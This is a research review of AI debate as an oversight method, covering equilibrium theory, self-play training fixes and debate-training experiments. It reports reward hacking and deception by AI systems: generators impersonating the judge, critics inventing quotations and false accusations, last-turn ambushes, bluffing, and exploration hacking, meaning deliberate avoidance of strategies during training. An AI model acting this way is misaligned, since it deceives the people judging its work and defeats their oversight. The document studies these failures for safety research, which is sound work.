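A solution to a PPAD problem is easy to check, even when it is hard to find. A developer can check for a first-order equilibrium by computing the self-play gradient and testing whether any small permitted change would bring a gain. A Nash equilibrium is harder to confirm. In the game with payoff xᵀBx − yᵀBy, the best reply is the x that maximizes the rating xᵀBx, and for a suitable B, finding it means finding the largest group of mutually linked nodes in a graph. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that a network is safe.

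The remaining option is to change the design of the game. In its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute looks for incentives that direct AI agents to desirable equilibria. Its open questions include whether debate would have different equilibria under other models of limited rationality, and which kind of equilibrium best describes interactions between AI systems.

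The safety case of Buhl and colleagues, described in the first section, makes three claims about equilibrium. Equilibrium here concerns a debater's average reward, so a debater may still play some individual debates badly. The table gives the evidence they propose for each claim and its main weakness.

| Claim | Proposed evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models of practical size can be in equilibrium | A proof for the chosen debate protocol | Training may not find those models |
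| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from further training, and outputs that look reasonable | Rewards can also level off when strategies circle |
| The local equilibrium is nearly global | Fast algorithms for related games, and evidence that the models have explored strong strategies | Nobody yet knows how to guarantee exploration |

The third claim, that training could find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, is the weakest. Buhl and colleagues support it by citing fast algorithms for games in which one player commits first and a table lists every strategy. They call this weak evidence, since no table could list the strategies in debate. They also warn that a model may know something from experience that it could defend only with a very large tree of arguments.

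They suggest that the main remaining danger is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. They admit that this ranking of dangers is mostly a hunch. To detect such behaviour, a developer could train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. The developer could also sample many answers from a trusted model and use the best to estimate how much reward was achievable. Neither method would solve the problem that the hardness theorems describe, because a model that isn't deliberately avoiding any strategy can still cycle or settle at a poor point.

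### Reading success from the prover's payoff

Buhl and colleagues had in mind the prover-estimator debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which addresses arguments that contain a flaw nobody can locate. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether a factor exists, but neither can find it. In earlier recursive debates, the opponent had to pick the faulty range and would usually pick the wrong one.

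In the new protocol, a prover called Alice answers the question and breaks her claim into subclaims. An estimator called Bob gives each subclaim a probability. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks it down further. Bob then gives probabilities to the new subclaims, and these imply a probability for the subclaim Alice picked. If the implied probability differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and he loses. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

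With ten ranges, Bob can give each a 10% chance of containing the factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't predict which estimate is wrong and earns very little.

Her payoff also depends on how sensitive the argument is to errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, a critic has to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100, because the chance that some step fails can be 100 times the chance that a given step fails.

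Let d be the depth of the debate. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob. Whatever strategy she uses, some Bob can limit her average payoff to

P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P(correct) is how often her answers are right and η is an error that a larger Bob can make smaller. The computation he needs, relative to hers, grows only polynomially with the length of the question, the depth and 1/η, but exponentially with the number of subclaims per round.

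A developer can use these bounds to estimate Alice's accuracy. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice can earn 1/256 per debate. If she averages 95% of that against the best Bob, her probability of being right must be at least 0.95 − 256η. A much lower payoff would show that training had failed, and that she either often answers wrongly or can't find a stable argument.

This only works if Bob plays close to his best reply, since a dishonest Alice could score just as well against a weak Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore ask for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to the strategy that does best when the follower plays a best reply. Alice can lead because honest play works against every Bob, while Bob has to follow because the proof constructs his strategy by consulting Alice's fixed strategy many times.

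Freezing Alice also makes Bob's training an ordinary optimisation problem without rotation, though he can still get stuck at a poor local optimum. If one network plays both roles, the developer must first freeze a separate copy to play Alice. However, the proof constructs Bob by a form of gradient descent that needs the correct answers at every step, so it doesn't provide a usable training method for questions too hard to judge directly.

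The equilibrium theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 1 − 5ε of the time under three demanding conditions. She must be able to answer every subclaim on all but at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and her arguments must be stable on all but at most the same fraction. Both players must also be less than ε/ρ^(d+1) from equilibrium, measured in payoff. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 3, this limit is about 0.00004, or one question in 25,600. The last round alone can be worth up to 1, so training would have to be very precise.

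Fragile arguments make this much worse. With ρ = 100 and d = 3, an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff falls to one part in 100 million. If she has no stable argument, the protocol may reject a true answer, but Bob can still defeat false ones. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects this by using each subclaim's overall probability of error instead.

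### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

Theorems about debate usually take the judge as given and leave out how the debaters learn what convinces that judge. Lechner and colleagues model this learning problem. In each round, a proposer answers a new question and two debaters argue. The debaters see only the judge's verdict, never the correct answer. They know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. The researchers count a mistake whenever the proposer's answer is wrong, whatever the verdict.

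How well competing debaters learn depends on what they try to optimise. One example has a single question with two possible answers and two arguments. The judge always gives the right verdict after the sound argument, but after the weak one it gives whichever verdict the responder argues for. In the worst case, a responder loses every round whatever it does, so if it only considers its worst-case losses, always agreeing with the proposer is as good as any other strategy. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the responder always agrees, the proposer then wins every round and never learns, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong.

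If the responder instead minimises the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long training lasts. In another example, though, debaters who compete under that objective can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest studying cooperative training. That would require both debaters to try to find the truth, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

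Even cooperating debaters can make many more mistakes when the judge gives wrong verdicts. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension as the number of mistakes the best deterministic cooperating debaters make in the worst case if every verdict is correct. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every round, a learner can limit its mistakes to slightly more than k when k labels are wrong and k is large. In debate, for some sets of judges, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times the dimension, whatever the debaters do. A randomised method keeps the expected number of mistakes below 16 times that product.

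For example, suppose the dimension is 20 and the judge is wrong in 1% of 100,000 rounds. An ordinary learner could keep its mistakes to somewhat more than 1,000. In debate, the proposer could make around 20,000 mistakes, up to a constant factor, which means being wrong about 20% of the time. Longer training wouldn't necessarily help, because the judge would keep making errors at the same rate.

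## Does sharing weights destabilise training? Evidence from language models playing games

The section on gradients showed that a shared network is exactly as stable as two separate copies near an equilibrium. That result assumes exact gradients and doesn't cover training far from equilibrium, where a language model usually starts. A model trained to win from both sides of a game might still receive conflicting updates. However, the clearest failures in experiments so far come from how the training code compares rewards, and developers have fixed them without separating the weights.

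### One model in both seats

*SPIRAL* trains one language model on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a betting game with a three-card deck) and a game about trading resources. The prompt states which player the model is. The model writes out its reasoning and then its move. At the end of the game, each player's text receives a reward of +1 if that player won, −1 if it lost and 0 for a draw.

The training rule is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which makes everything a player wrote more or less likely in proportion to its return R. SPIRAL adds role-conditioned advantage estimation (RAE), which keeps a running average b of the returns for each role in each game. After every game it computes

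b ← αb + (1 − α)R, A = R − b,

where α is between 0 and 1. The advantage A then replaces R in the update. If the first player usually wins, one more win from that seat earns little credit, while a win from the second seat earns a lot.

Without RAE, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it gave only bare moves such as "bet". Its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With RAE, its answers stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and its score rose from 40% to 47%. *Vision-Zero* (2025) reports a similar result for models that process images, in a game with one spy and several civilians. When the researchers removed the correction for each role's advantage, the model no longer learned effectively from rewards based on wins and losses.

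Both versions of SPIRAL share weights between the players, so comparing them shows that the baseline matters, but it doesn't show whether separate weights would have helped.

### How a common baseline misleads the update

The average return over both seats is always zero, so a single baseline for both would also be zero, which is the same as having no baseline.

Suppose the first player wins 80% of games. The second player has two replies, A and B, and uses them equally often. It wins 30% of the time with A and 10% with B, so its average return is −0.6.

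| Second player's reply | Average return | Average advantage, common baseline of 0 | Average advantage, own baseline of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| B | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

With the common baseline, training discourages both replies and can improve play only by discouraging B more than A. If the second player happens to choose A four times and B once in a small batch, with average results, A receives a total of −1.6 and B −0.8, so the update makes A less likely even though it is the better reply. With the second player's own baseline, A receives +0.8 and B −0.2, so A becomes more likely.

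These errors cancel over many batches, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the player's actions changes the variance of the update but not its average. In this example, the seat's own baseline reduces that variance by more than a third.

SPIRAL likewise attributes the collapse to noisy gradients. Noise can also make training collapse without opposed roles. Nie and colleagues trained a model to solve payoff tables, with one reward for the whole answer. When they cut the effective batch size to two, gradient norms spiked to as much as 93 times their usual size and training collapsed within 500 steps.

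Two separate networks would normally each keep their own baseline, so they would avoid this problem. RAE gives a shared network the same protection by storing one extra number for each role in each game.

### When the learning signal cancels exactly

Under the cancellation theorem of Nie and colleagues, one way of scoring self-play gives no learning signal. In their games, the model reads a payoff table and writes a strategy for each side, so the training code could score the same output as both the row player's and the column player's. The theorem concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that samples a group of outputs and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that output's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

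Suppose the model writes two outputs, which receive rewards of 1.4 and 0.2 as the row player and −1.4 and −0.2 as the column player. If all four rewards go into one group, their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so the advantages equal the rewards.

| Output | Advantage as row player | Advantage as column player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Second | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

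Both advantages in each pair multiply the gradient of the same text, so the two updates cancel exactly. Larger batches don't help, because the cancellation happens within each output. If training includes a KL penalty, the weights may still move, but only towards the reference model.

Normalising the rewards separately for each role doesn't help either if both roles still score the same outputs. The row rewards have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The column rewards give −1 and +1, so the two advantages for each output again sum to zero.

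Nie and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply to set-ups with separate copies of the policy or with asymmetric normalisation groups. It also doesn't apply to SPIRAL, where each player writes its own text, so the two updates generally don't cancel. The exact cancellation therefore comes from giving one text two opposite rewards, and a developer can avoid this while still sharing the weights.

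Nie and colleagues avoided instability by rewarding each pair of strategies for being hard to exploit. After training only on payoff tables with two or three choices per player, the model solved 37% of games with five choices, up from 2%. A game counted as solved if the best of four attempts had an exploitability below 10% of the maximum. The share solved ranged from 14% to 58% across training runs. This reward isn't practical for debate, where nobody can compute exploitability directly.

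### Stalled self-play in social language games

Even with separate baselines, training can run out of learning signal. *Breaking the Impasse* studied three conversational games. In Don't Say It, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In Negotiation, players trade five resources they value differently, and in Two Dollar, they split a sum of money while following secret instructions.

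In Negotiation, the model's training reward and the length of its games rose as expected, but its win rate against a fixed Gemini 2.0 model fell. The average reward can rise without better strategy if the model makes fewer invalid moves, because these lose 1.5 points each, while wins and losses cancel across the two seats.

The researchers traced the stall to predictable results. They measured match entropy,

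H = −(p_win ln p_win + p_draw ln p_draw + p_loss ln p_loss)/ln 3,

which is 1 when the three results are equally common and 0 when one is certain. It soon fell almost to zero. If a player always gets the same result, the baseline matches the return, the advantage is zero and learning stops. Match entropy needs to be measured separately for each seat. If the first player always wins, H is 0 for each seat, but the pooled results are half wins and half losses, which gives 0.63.

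Their remedy, dual-scale evolutionary policy training (DEPT), keeps a fast and a slow running average of each role's returns. It intervenes when the two averages agree and match entropy is low, with strength

λ = (1 − tanh|b_fast − b_slow|)√(1 − H).

Normally the baseline is b_slow. As λ approaches 1, the baseline for the most common result moves towards the highest value b_fast has ever reached, and the baseline for every other result moves towards the lowest.

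Suppose one role loses 95% of its games and wins the rest, both of its averages are −0.9, and its b_fast has ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. Then λ is about 0.9. DEPT changes the advantage of a loss from −0.1 to −1.7 and leaves the advantage of a win at 1.9. The difference between them, which sets the strength of the average update, rises from 2 to 3.6. For the role that usually wins, the difference falls from 2 to 0.4. DEPT therefore helps the weaker role catch up.

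The table shows win rates for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, averaged over games against GPT-5.1 and two Gemini models.

| Game | SPIRAL's method | Best earlier method | DEPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Say It | 45.9% | 45.9% | 56.7% |
| Negotiation | 16.8% | 20.7% | 32.4% |
| Two Dollar | 27.7% | 27.9% | 34.1% |

In Negotiation, the earlier methods were evaluated at their best checkpoints and DEPT at its last, so the comparison probably understates DEPT's advantage. But none of the opponents was trained to beat the model, so the results don't measure exploitability.

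DEPT may also move training away from equilibrium. Its baseline depends on the result, and therefore on the player's actions, so it can change what training rewards. If 95% of games are drawn, wins and losses are equally rare, and b_fast has the same range as before, a draw has an advantage of −0.8 and a loss only −0.2. Training then penalises a draw more than a loss, even though perfect play by both sides may lead to a draw.

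### Baselines for hundreds of games

Li and colleagues found a different weakness in RAE when they expanded the training set. Their system, GameSmith, uses a language model to write new zero-sum games and checks each one before use. It produced 29 families with 336 variants from SPIRAL's three games. RAE needs a running average for each variant and seat, but most variants appear only a few times in training, so many averages are unreliable.

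Their replacement, the corpus-regularised advantage baseline (CRAB), combines two estimates of the expected return:

b = (Kȳ + κm)/(K + κ).

Here ȳ is the average return in the K other games of the same variant that the model played from the same seat in the current batch. The prediction m comes from a simple model of how rules, board size and seat affect returns, fitted to earlier batches. The constant κ is 4. The main runs play each sampled variant five times, so K is usually also 4 and the two estimates get equal weight. If the other four games were one win and three losses, ȳ is −0.5. If m is −0.1, the baseline is then −0.3.

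The model first learned from games played by a larger model, which brought its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks to 62.5%. Self-play with CRAB raised the average to 64.9%, compared with 62.7% for RAE on the same games. The RAE figure comes from its best checkpoint, and RAE scored below the starting point for most of the run. CRAB scored higher than RAE on all four models tested, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how good each position is, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from combining information across games.

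Training on a larger, more varied set of games also kept results less predictable. Draws rose from around 10% to between 25% and 31% during training on SPIRAL's three games, but stayed between roughly 3% and 15% on the larger set.

Models with better reasoning scores don't necessarily play better. Li and colleagues tested the models against a fixed opponent on 54 variants they had not trained on. Self-play with GameSmith and CRAB raised the share of series won from 39.7% to 42.5%. Self-play on SPIRAL's games with RAE produced a larger gain, from 26.7% to 33.5%, though from a lower starting point.

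### Shared against separate weights

No published experiment appears to have compared shared and separate weights in language models trained on the same zero-sum game, with everything else kept equal. Researchers have used both designs in safety training, where an attacker tries to get a harmful answer and a defender tries to avoid giving one. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains two models at the same time with separate weights. It argues that the attacker's and defender's goals are not exact opposites, so the game shouldn't be zero-sum. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses one model in both roles. The two projects differ in too many other ways for their results to show the effect of sharing weights.

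In the second project, self-play with written-out reasoning had a side effect. It lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test from 63% to 44%. Self-play without written-out reasoning lowered the score only to 62%, which suggests that playing two opposed roles did little damage by itself on that test.

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), an older experiment, varied the objective instead of the weights. It trained models on one negotiation task with cooperative, partly competitive and strictly competitive objectives. Self-play improved the models greatly under the first two objectives but very little under the third, where they tended to overfit. Strict competition seems to make self-play harder, but the experiment can't show whether separate networks would have done better.

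### Telling three failures apart

A model's win rate against recent copies of itself gives very little information about how training is going. In SPIRAL, the model's win rate against its version from 16 steps earlier was 52.3% at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Yet training on all three games raised its average win rate against a fixed Gemini model, over six games, from 18.7% to 59.5%. The win rate against recent copies would also stay near 50% if the roles' gradients cancelled, if strategies cycled or if the model's play had lost its variety.

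| Failure | Gradient from each role | Sum of the two gradients | Newest checkpoint against older ones | Repeated play from the same position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled gradients | Large | Near zero | About even, because the model hardly changes | Can remain varied |
| Cycling | Large | Large | Beats some and loses to others | Changes between checkpoints |
| Loss of variety | Near zero | Near zero | About even once training stalls | Nearly the same each time |

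A developer can detect cancellation by computing each role's gradient separately and comparing their lengths with the length of their sum. If each has length 1 and the sum has length 0.1, the two roles' updates almost completely cancel. The batches must be large enough for two gradients from the same role to agree, since otherwise the comparison mostly measures noise. Cancellation did not cause SPIRAL's collapse without RAE, because the model changed a great deal.

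Playing every saved checkpoint against every other reveals cycling, because the results then contain loops, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, that no single strength rating can explain. Tests of variety within one batch can miss this. *R-Diverse* (2026) examined self-play in which a model writes and solves problems, and found that encouraging variety only within the current batch let training return to the same kinds of problem in later rounds. Developers therefore also need to compare each batch with earlier ones.

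The easiest way to measure loss of variety is to sample many moves from the same position. If four moves are equally good, a model that always plays the same one is as accurate as a model that plays all four equally often, but its moves have an entropy of 0 bits instead of 2. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) made this kind of comparison for models that learned board games from examples. These models often lost more entropy than their accuracy required, so imitation may reduce variety before self-play begins.

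*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the problems a model wrote for itself stopped becoming usefully different early in training, and that standard measures of word variety didn't detect this. *Breaking the Impasse* instead compared the meanings of moves with an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, and found that DEPT's moves were less alike than those of the other methods. Together with the low match entropy, this suggests that the stalled models had lost variety. Without games between checkpoints, it doesn't rule out that they had also been cycling.

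A network can have small gradients, predictable play and evenly matched results against older checkpoints either because it has reached equilibrium or because training has stalled. To tell which, the developer still needs the earlier test of training an opponent against a frozen copy of the network.

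## Does debate training reach the equilibrium that oversight needs?

Fixed rules decide who wins the games in the previous section, but a debate is decided by a judge, who can make mistakes. Debaters in training might never settle, or they might settle on whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true. Experiments up to late 2026 suggest that debate training can settle, but they also show debaters learning to exploit the judge.

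*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports an early experiment on reading questions with two possible answers. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the debaters had trained by self-play. Refutation seems to have contributed little, because the judge did almost as well when each model argued without seeing the other's case. Each debater also had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the models could learn to be more persuasive but not that honest answers win.

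### One model as generator and critic

A later experiment at Google DeepMind let the model choose its own answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, both as a generator that writes a solution and as a critic that attacks it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges whether the generator's final answer is correct. The judge's weights stay frozen during training, and it votes eight times on each debate. If a fraction r of the votes favour the generator, the generator receives r and the critic receives 1 − r. These rewards always sum to 1, so subtracting ½ from each would make the game zero-sum without changing the incentives.

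The prompt tells the model its role. For each problem, the program picks one turn at random, samples several versions of it and plays out the debate from each. Only the sampled turn contributes to the gradient, so the other player serves as the frozen copy that self-play needs. Each text is also written by one player and receives one reward, so the exact cancellation that Nie and colleagues proved for outputs scored in both roles cannot occur.

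Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep two-player training stable. Either rotation or noisy rewards could make such a cut necessary, and they don't describe what went wrong at the higher rate. They note that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning when they share weights, and that separate weights would double the memory needed. They didn't try separate weights, so the amount of interference is unknown. The training algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell whether a penalty on the policy helped stabilise training.

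The table compares three sources of reward, using problems that the model had not trained on.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the runs with the judge alone and the run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The estimate also rests on only three runs without a critic, four with one (under differing word limits and prompts), and one with true answers.

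The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, which it did about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. A developer who has no true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so keeping accuracy near its peak is worth more than raising the peak by two points.

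### Did the players settle?

A steady win rate in self-play doesn't show that training has settled, so Kenton and colleagues played each generator checkpoint against the critic from the same point in training and against critics from 5% of training earlier and later. Against a given critic, newer generators did better until about 40% of the way through training. Critics improved for roughly the first 25%. After the 40% point, neither role improved consistently, and the team saw no clear cycling. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time as the generator.

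This plateau is evidence against fast cycles. In the game u(a, b) = ab, where the players circle forever, a slightly newer version of a still does better on average against a given b because it has had longer to adapt. A cycle would therefore look like continual progress.

A slow or small cycle could still go undetected. Suppose the generator's win rate is ½ + 0.1ab, where the generator sets a and the critic sets b, and that a and b circle the origin at distance 1. If a lap takes the last 60% of training, a generator from 5% of training later wins only 2.5 percentage points more on average against the same critic. If a lap takes twice as long, the gain is 1.3 points. Sampling noise could hide either gain, even though a generator that chose the best a could at times win 60% of the time. Playing checkpoints from 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of training against one another would be a better test for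 slow cycles, since the differences between them would be larger.

Testing against neighbouring checkpoints can't measure exploitability either, because they have all trained against almost the same opponents. Measuring it would take a new critic trained specifically to beat the finished generator, like the attackers that beat KataGo.

No published experiment appears to have trained an attacker against a finished debater. Kenton and colleagues did something close to this for a different purpose. They trained a critic against frozen solutions, but the solutions came from the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than the finished generator, and they rewarded the critic for being right, or for convincing the judge of the truth, rather than for winning.

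### Critics that win by being loud

The plateau depends on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy collapsed in these runs. The critic has the advantage of moving second, so it can fit its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any attack. The judge also favoured longer text.

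One-sided results leave little to learn from, as in the language games where self-play stalled. If the judge accepts a solution only 2% of the time, and its eight votes are independent, 85% of solutions receive no votes. Most comparisons between a better solution and a worse one then tie at zero. At an acceptance rate of 40%, fewer than 2% of solutions receive no votes.

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing longer ones. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy followed a similar course under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. They conclude that debate training probably leads the players to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts them. Like the penalties discussed earlier, a word limit makes training more stable by changing the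 game. A subtle error may take more than 100 words to explain, so a long critique might defeat a solution that survives short ones.

Even under the limit, the critic sometimes quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, though it also pointed out steps that the generator had really skipped. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, although its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The reward explains this change, since conceding only helps the generator.

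The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator rebut the critic raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal, even though the rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations. Rebuttals did not help with the standard judge.

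The paper also discusses a concurrent experiment by another team, in which the generator's share of correct solutions rose while the judge got worse. That team trained the open model Qwen3-30B on an easier set of mathematics problems, again with a weaker judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a longer version of the debate, the critic agreed that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of these problems, which they think is why the other team capped its reasoning at 768 tokens. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why the judge got worse in only one of them.

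### Does the critic need training at all?

If an untrained critic worked as well as a trained one, most of the difficulties in the earlier sections would disappear, because the generator would face a fixed opponent instead of cycling with one that keeps changing.

Kenton and colleagues report that, in preliminary runs, using a frozen critic was no better than using no critic, and sometimes worse, but they give no figures. They conclude that training the critic together with the generator is essential. Two studies that used no reinforcement learning found untrained critics more useful.

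*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether a critic helps a weaker judge label solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles as right or wrong. The critic was free to agree with the solution. The baseline was consultancy, in which the solver argues for its own answer and nobody replies. The judge's labels were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. An untrained critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

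In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its presence made the judge less careful. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, gpt-oss-20B as judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. Further rounds of argument changed almost nothing in any pairing.

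The research group Arcadia Alignment went a step further in 2026 and imitated training by selection. For each of 28 questions, it sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every pair. A "best-of-n" proposer draws n solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), it keeps the one ranked k with probability

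(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the best one has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. A best-of-m critic works the same way but keeps the critique that lowers the score most. The experimenters can therefore increase the selection pressure on each side separately by raising n or m, without any training.

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate on programming questions, even though the judge approved more of them. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this. Choosing the strongest of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference in programming, logic puzzles or formal proofs. Arcadia Alignment notes that it could have missed a small benefit because there were so few questions. Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming questions, where the critic could sometimes work out a counterexample.

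One of these counterexamples shows how little the judge checked. The question asks how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a tree with several equal branches. A program answered with a formula that gives 6 for two branches of length one. In an ordinary critique, the critic also calculated 6 but called the match accidental, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. In the strongest critique, the critic calculated 4 and declared the formula refuted, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct value is 5, so the critic was right to reject the formula but had also miscalculated. The walk takes one step to the first tip, one step back, and then three more on average to reach the other tip.

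Several differences could explain why untrained critics helped in these studies but not in the DeepMind runs. One is that Elasky and colleagues measured how accurately the judge labels solutions from models that had not been trained to get past it. Suppose a frozen critic exposes 90% of ordinary errors but only 10% of errors concealed by an appeal to a famous theorem. If 1% of wrong solutions contain concealed errors, the judge accepts about 11% of wrong solutions, so its labels look accurate. Training then rewards the wrong solutions that the judge accepts. Once all wrong solutions contain concealed errors, the judge accepts 90% of them, although neither the critic nor the judge has changed. A critic that keeps training might learn to expose these errors.

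Arcadia Alignment did put selection pressure on the solutions, but only within one question at a time, by choosing among 50 samples. Unlike reinforcement learning, this can't discover a trick that the model never uses or carry a trick from one question to the next. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the ability to persuade the judge transferred to new problems more readily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses whatever the question.

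Arcadia Alignment's unselected critic gives each solution a score averaged over 50 critiques, whereas the DeepMind system samples one critique per solution. If the judge's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across critiques, the average of 50 has a standard error of about 0.04. In a follow-up analysis of the Arcadia data, averaging accounted for most of the benefit of extra critiques, and picking the harshest one added little except on programming questions with rebuttals. A developer could also average several critiques of each solution during training, though this would take more compute.

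Together, these results suggest that a fixed critic is enough to label or select answers, but that long training needs a critic that adapts. The evidence for the second claim comes from runs without published figures, and nobody has yet reported a comparison of fixed and adaptive critics over a full training run.

A trained critic may still share the generator's blind spots, particularly when one set of weights plays both roles. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the Elasky experiments, observed that the debaters and judge in every pairing came from the same model family and so might miss the same errors. The researchers agreed that this was likely and planned to test mixed families. Tseng and colleagues suspected that the Go programs' weakness had a similar cause.

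### An equilibrium of the judge's game

If training settles and no attacker can beat the result, the players are at an equilibrium of the game that the judge's verdicts define. They may still be dishonest, as a small example shows. Each entry in the table is the probability that the judge accepts the generator's answer.

| Generator's answer | Critic concedes if the answer is right | Critic always attacks |
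|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 40% |
| Plainly wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong but well disguised | 60% | 50% |

The critic is rewarded for a low score, so it always attacks. If the generator has not discovered the disguised answers, its best reply is a correct answer. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy, even though the judge rejects 60% of correct answers. The concurrent experiment with Qwen3-30B looked similar. Solutions improved, but the critic was dishonest and the judge became increasingly unreliable.

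Once the generator discovers disguised answers, the only equilibrium is one where it gives wrong answers. Training could converge to that point with no cycling and an exploitability of zero, and every remedy in the earlier sections would help it get there. For the generator to be honest at equilibrium, correct answers have to survive the strongest available critique more often than wrong ones do, which depends on the judge and the rules of the debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warned in 2019 that a debater might find a "bug" in a human judge, or win with threats and bribes that the judge believed but the debater could never carry out.

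The DeepMind experiment used cross-play to test whether the players had settled into stable strategies, and used accuracy and the judge's agreement with the true answers to test whether those strategies were good. The second test was possible only because mathematics problems have known answers. Even on these problems, accuracy levelled off below what training on true answers achieved, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why. The generator may have stopped learning early, or it may have reached the best strategy for this judge. Training an attacker against the finished generator would help distinguish these explanations.

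In other runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed the generator to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. When they also instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge, training did not correct the critic. It kept claiming arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge kept accepting these claims, but the generator's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

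Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this outcome. They keep only the generator's first answer when they deploy the model, and they compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues a case whether or not it is true. Their aim is weaker than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped that both debaters would be honest in every equilibrium. Letting the critic bluff is also awkward when the two roles share weights, because the network that answers users has also learned to bluff. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a model rewarded for cheating in one setting may become more willing to cheat in others. Bluffing as a critic could have the same effect, and their experiments did not test for it.

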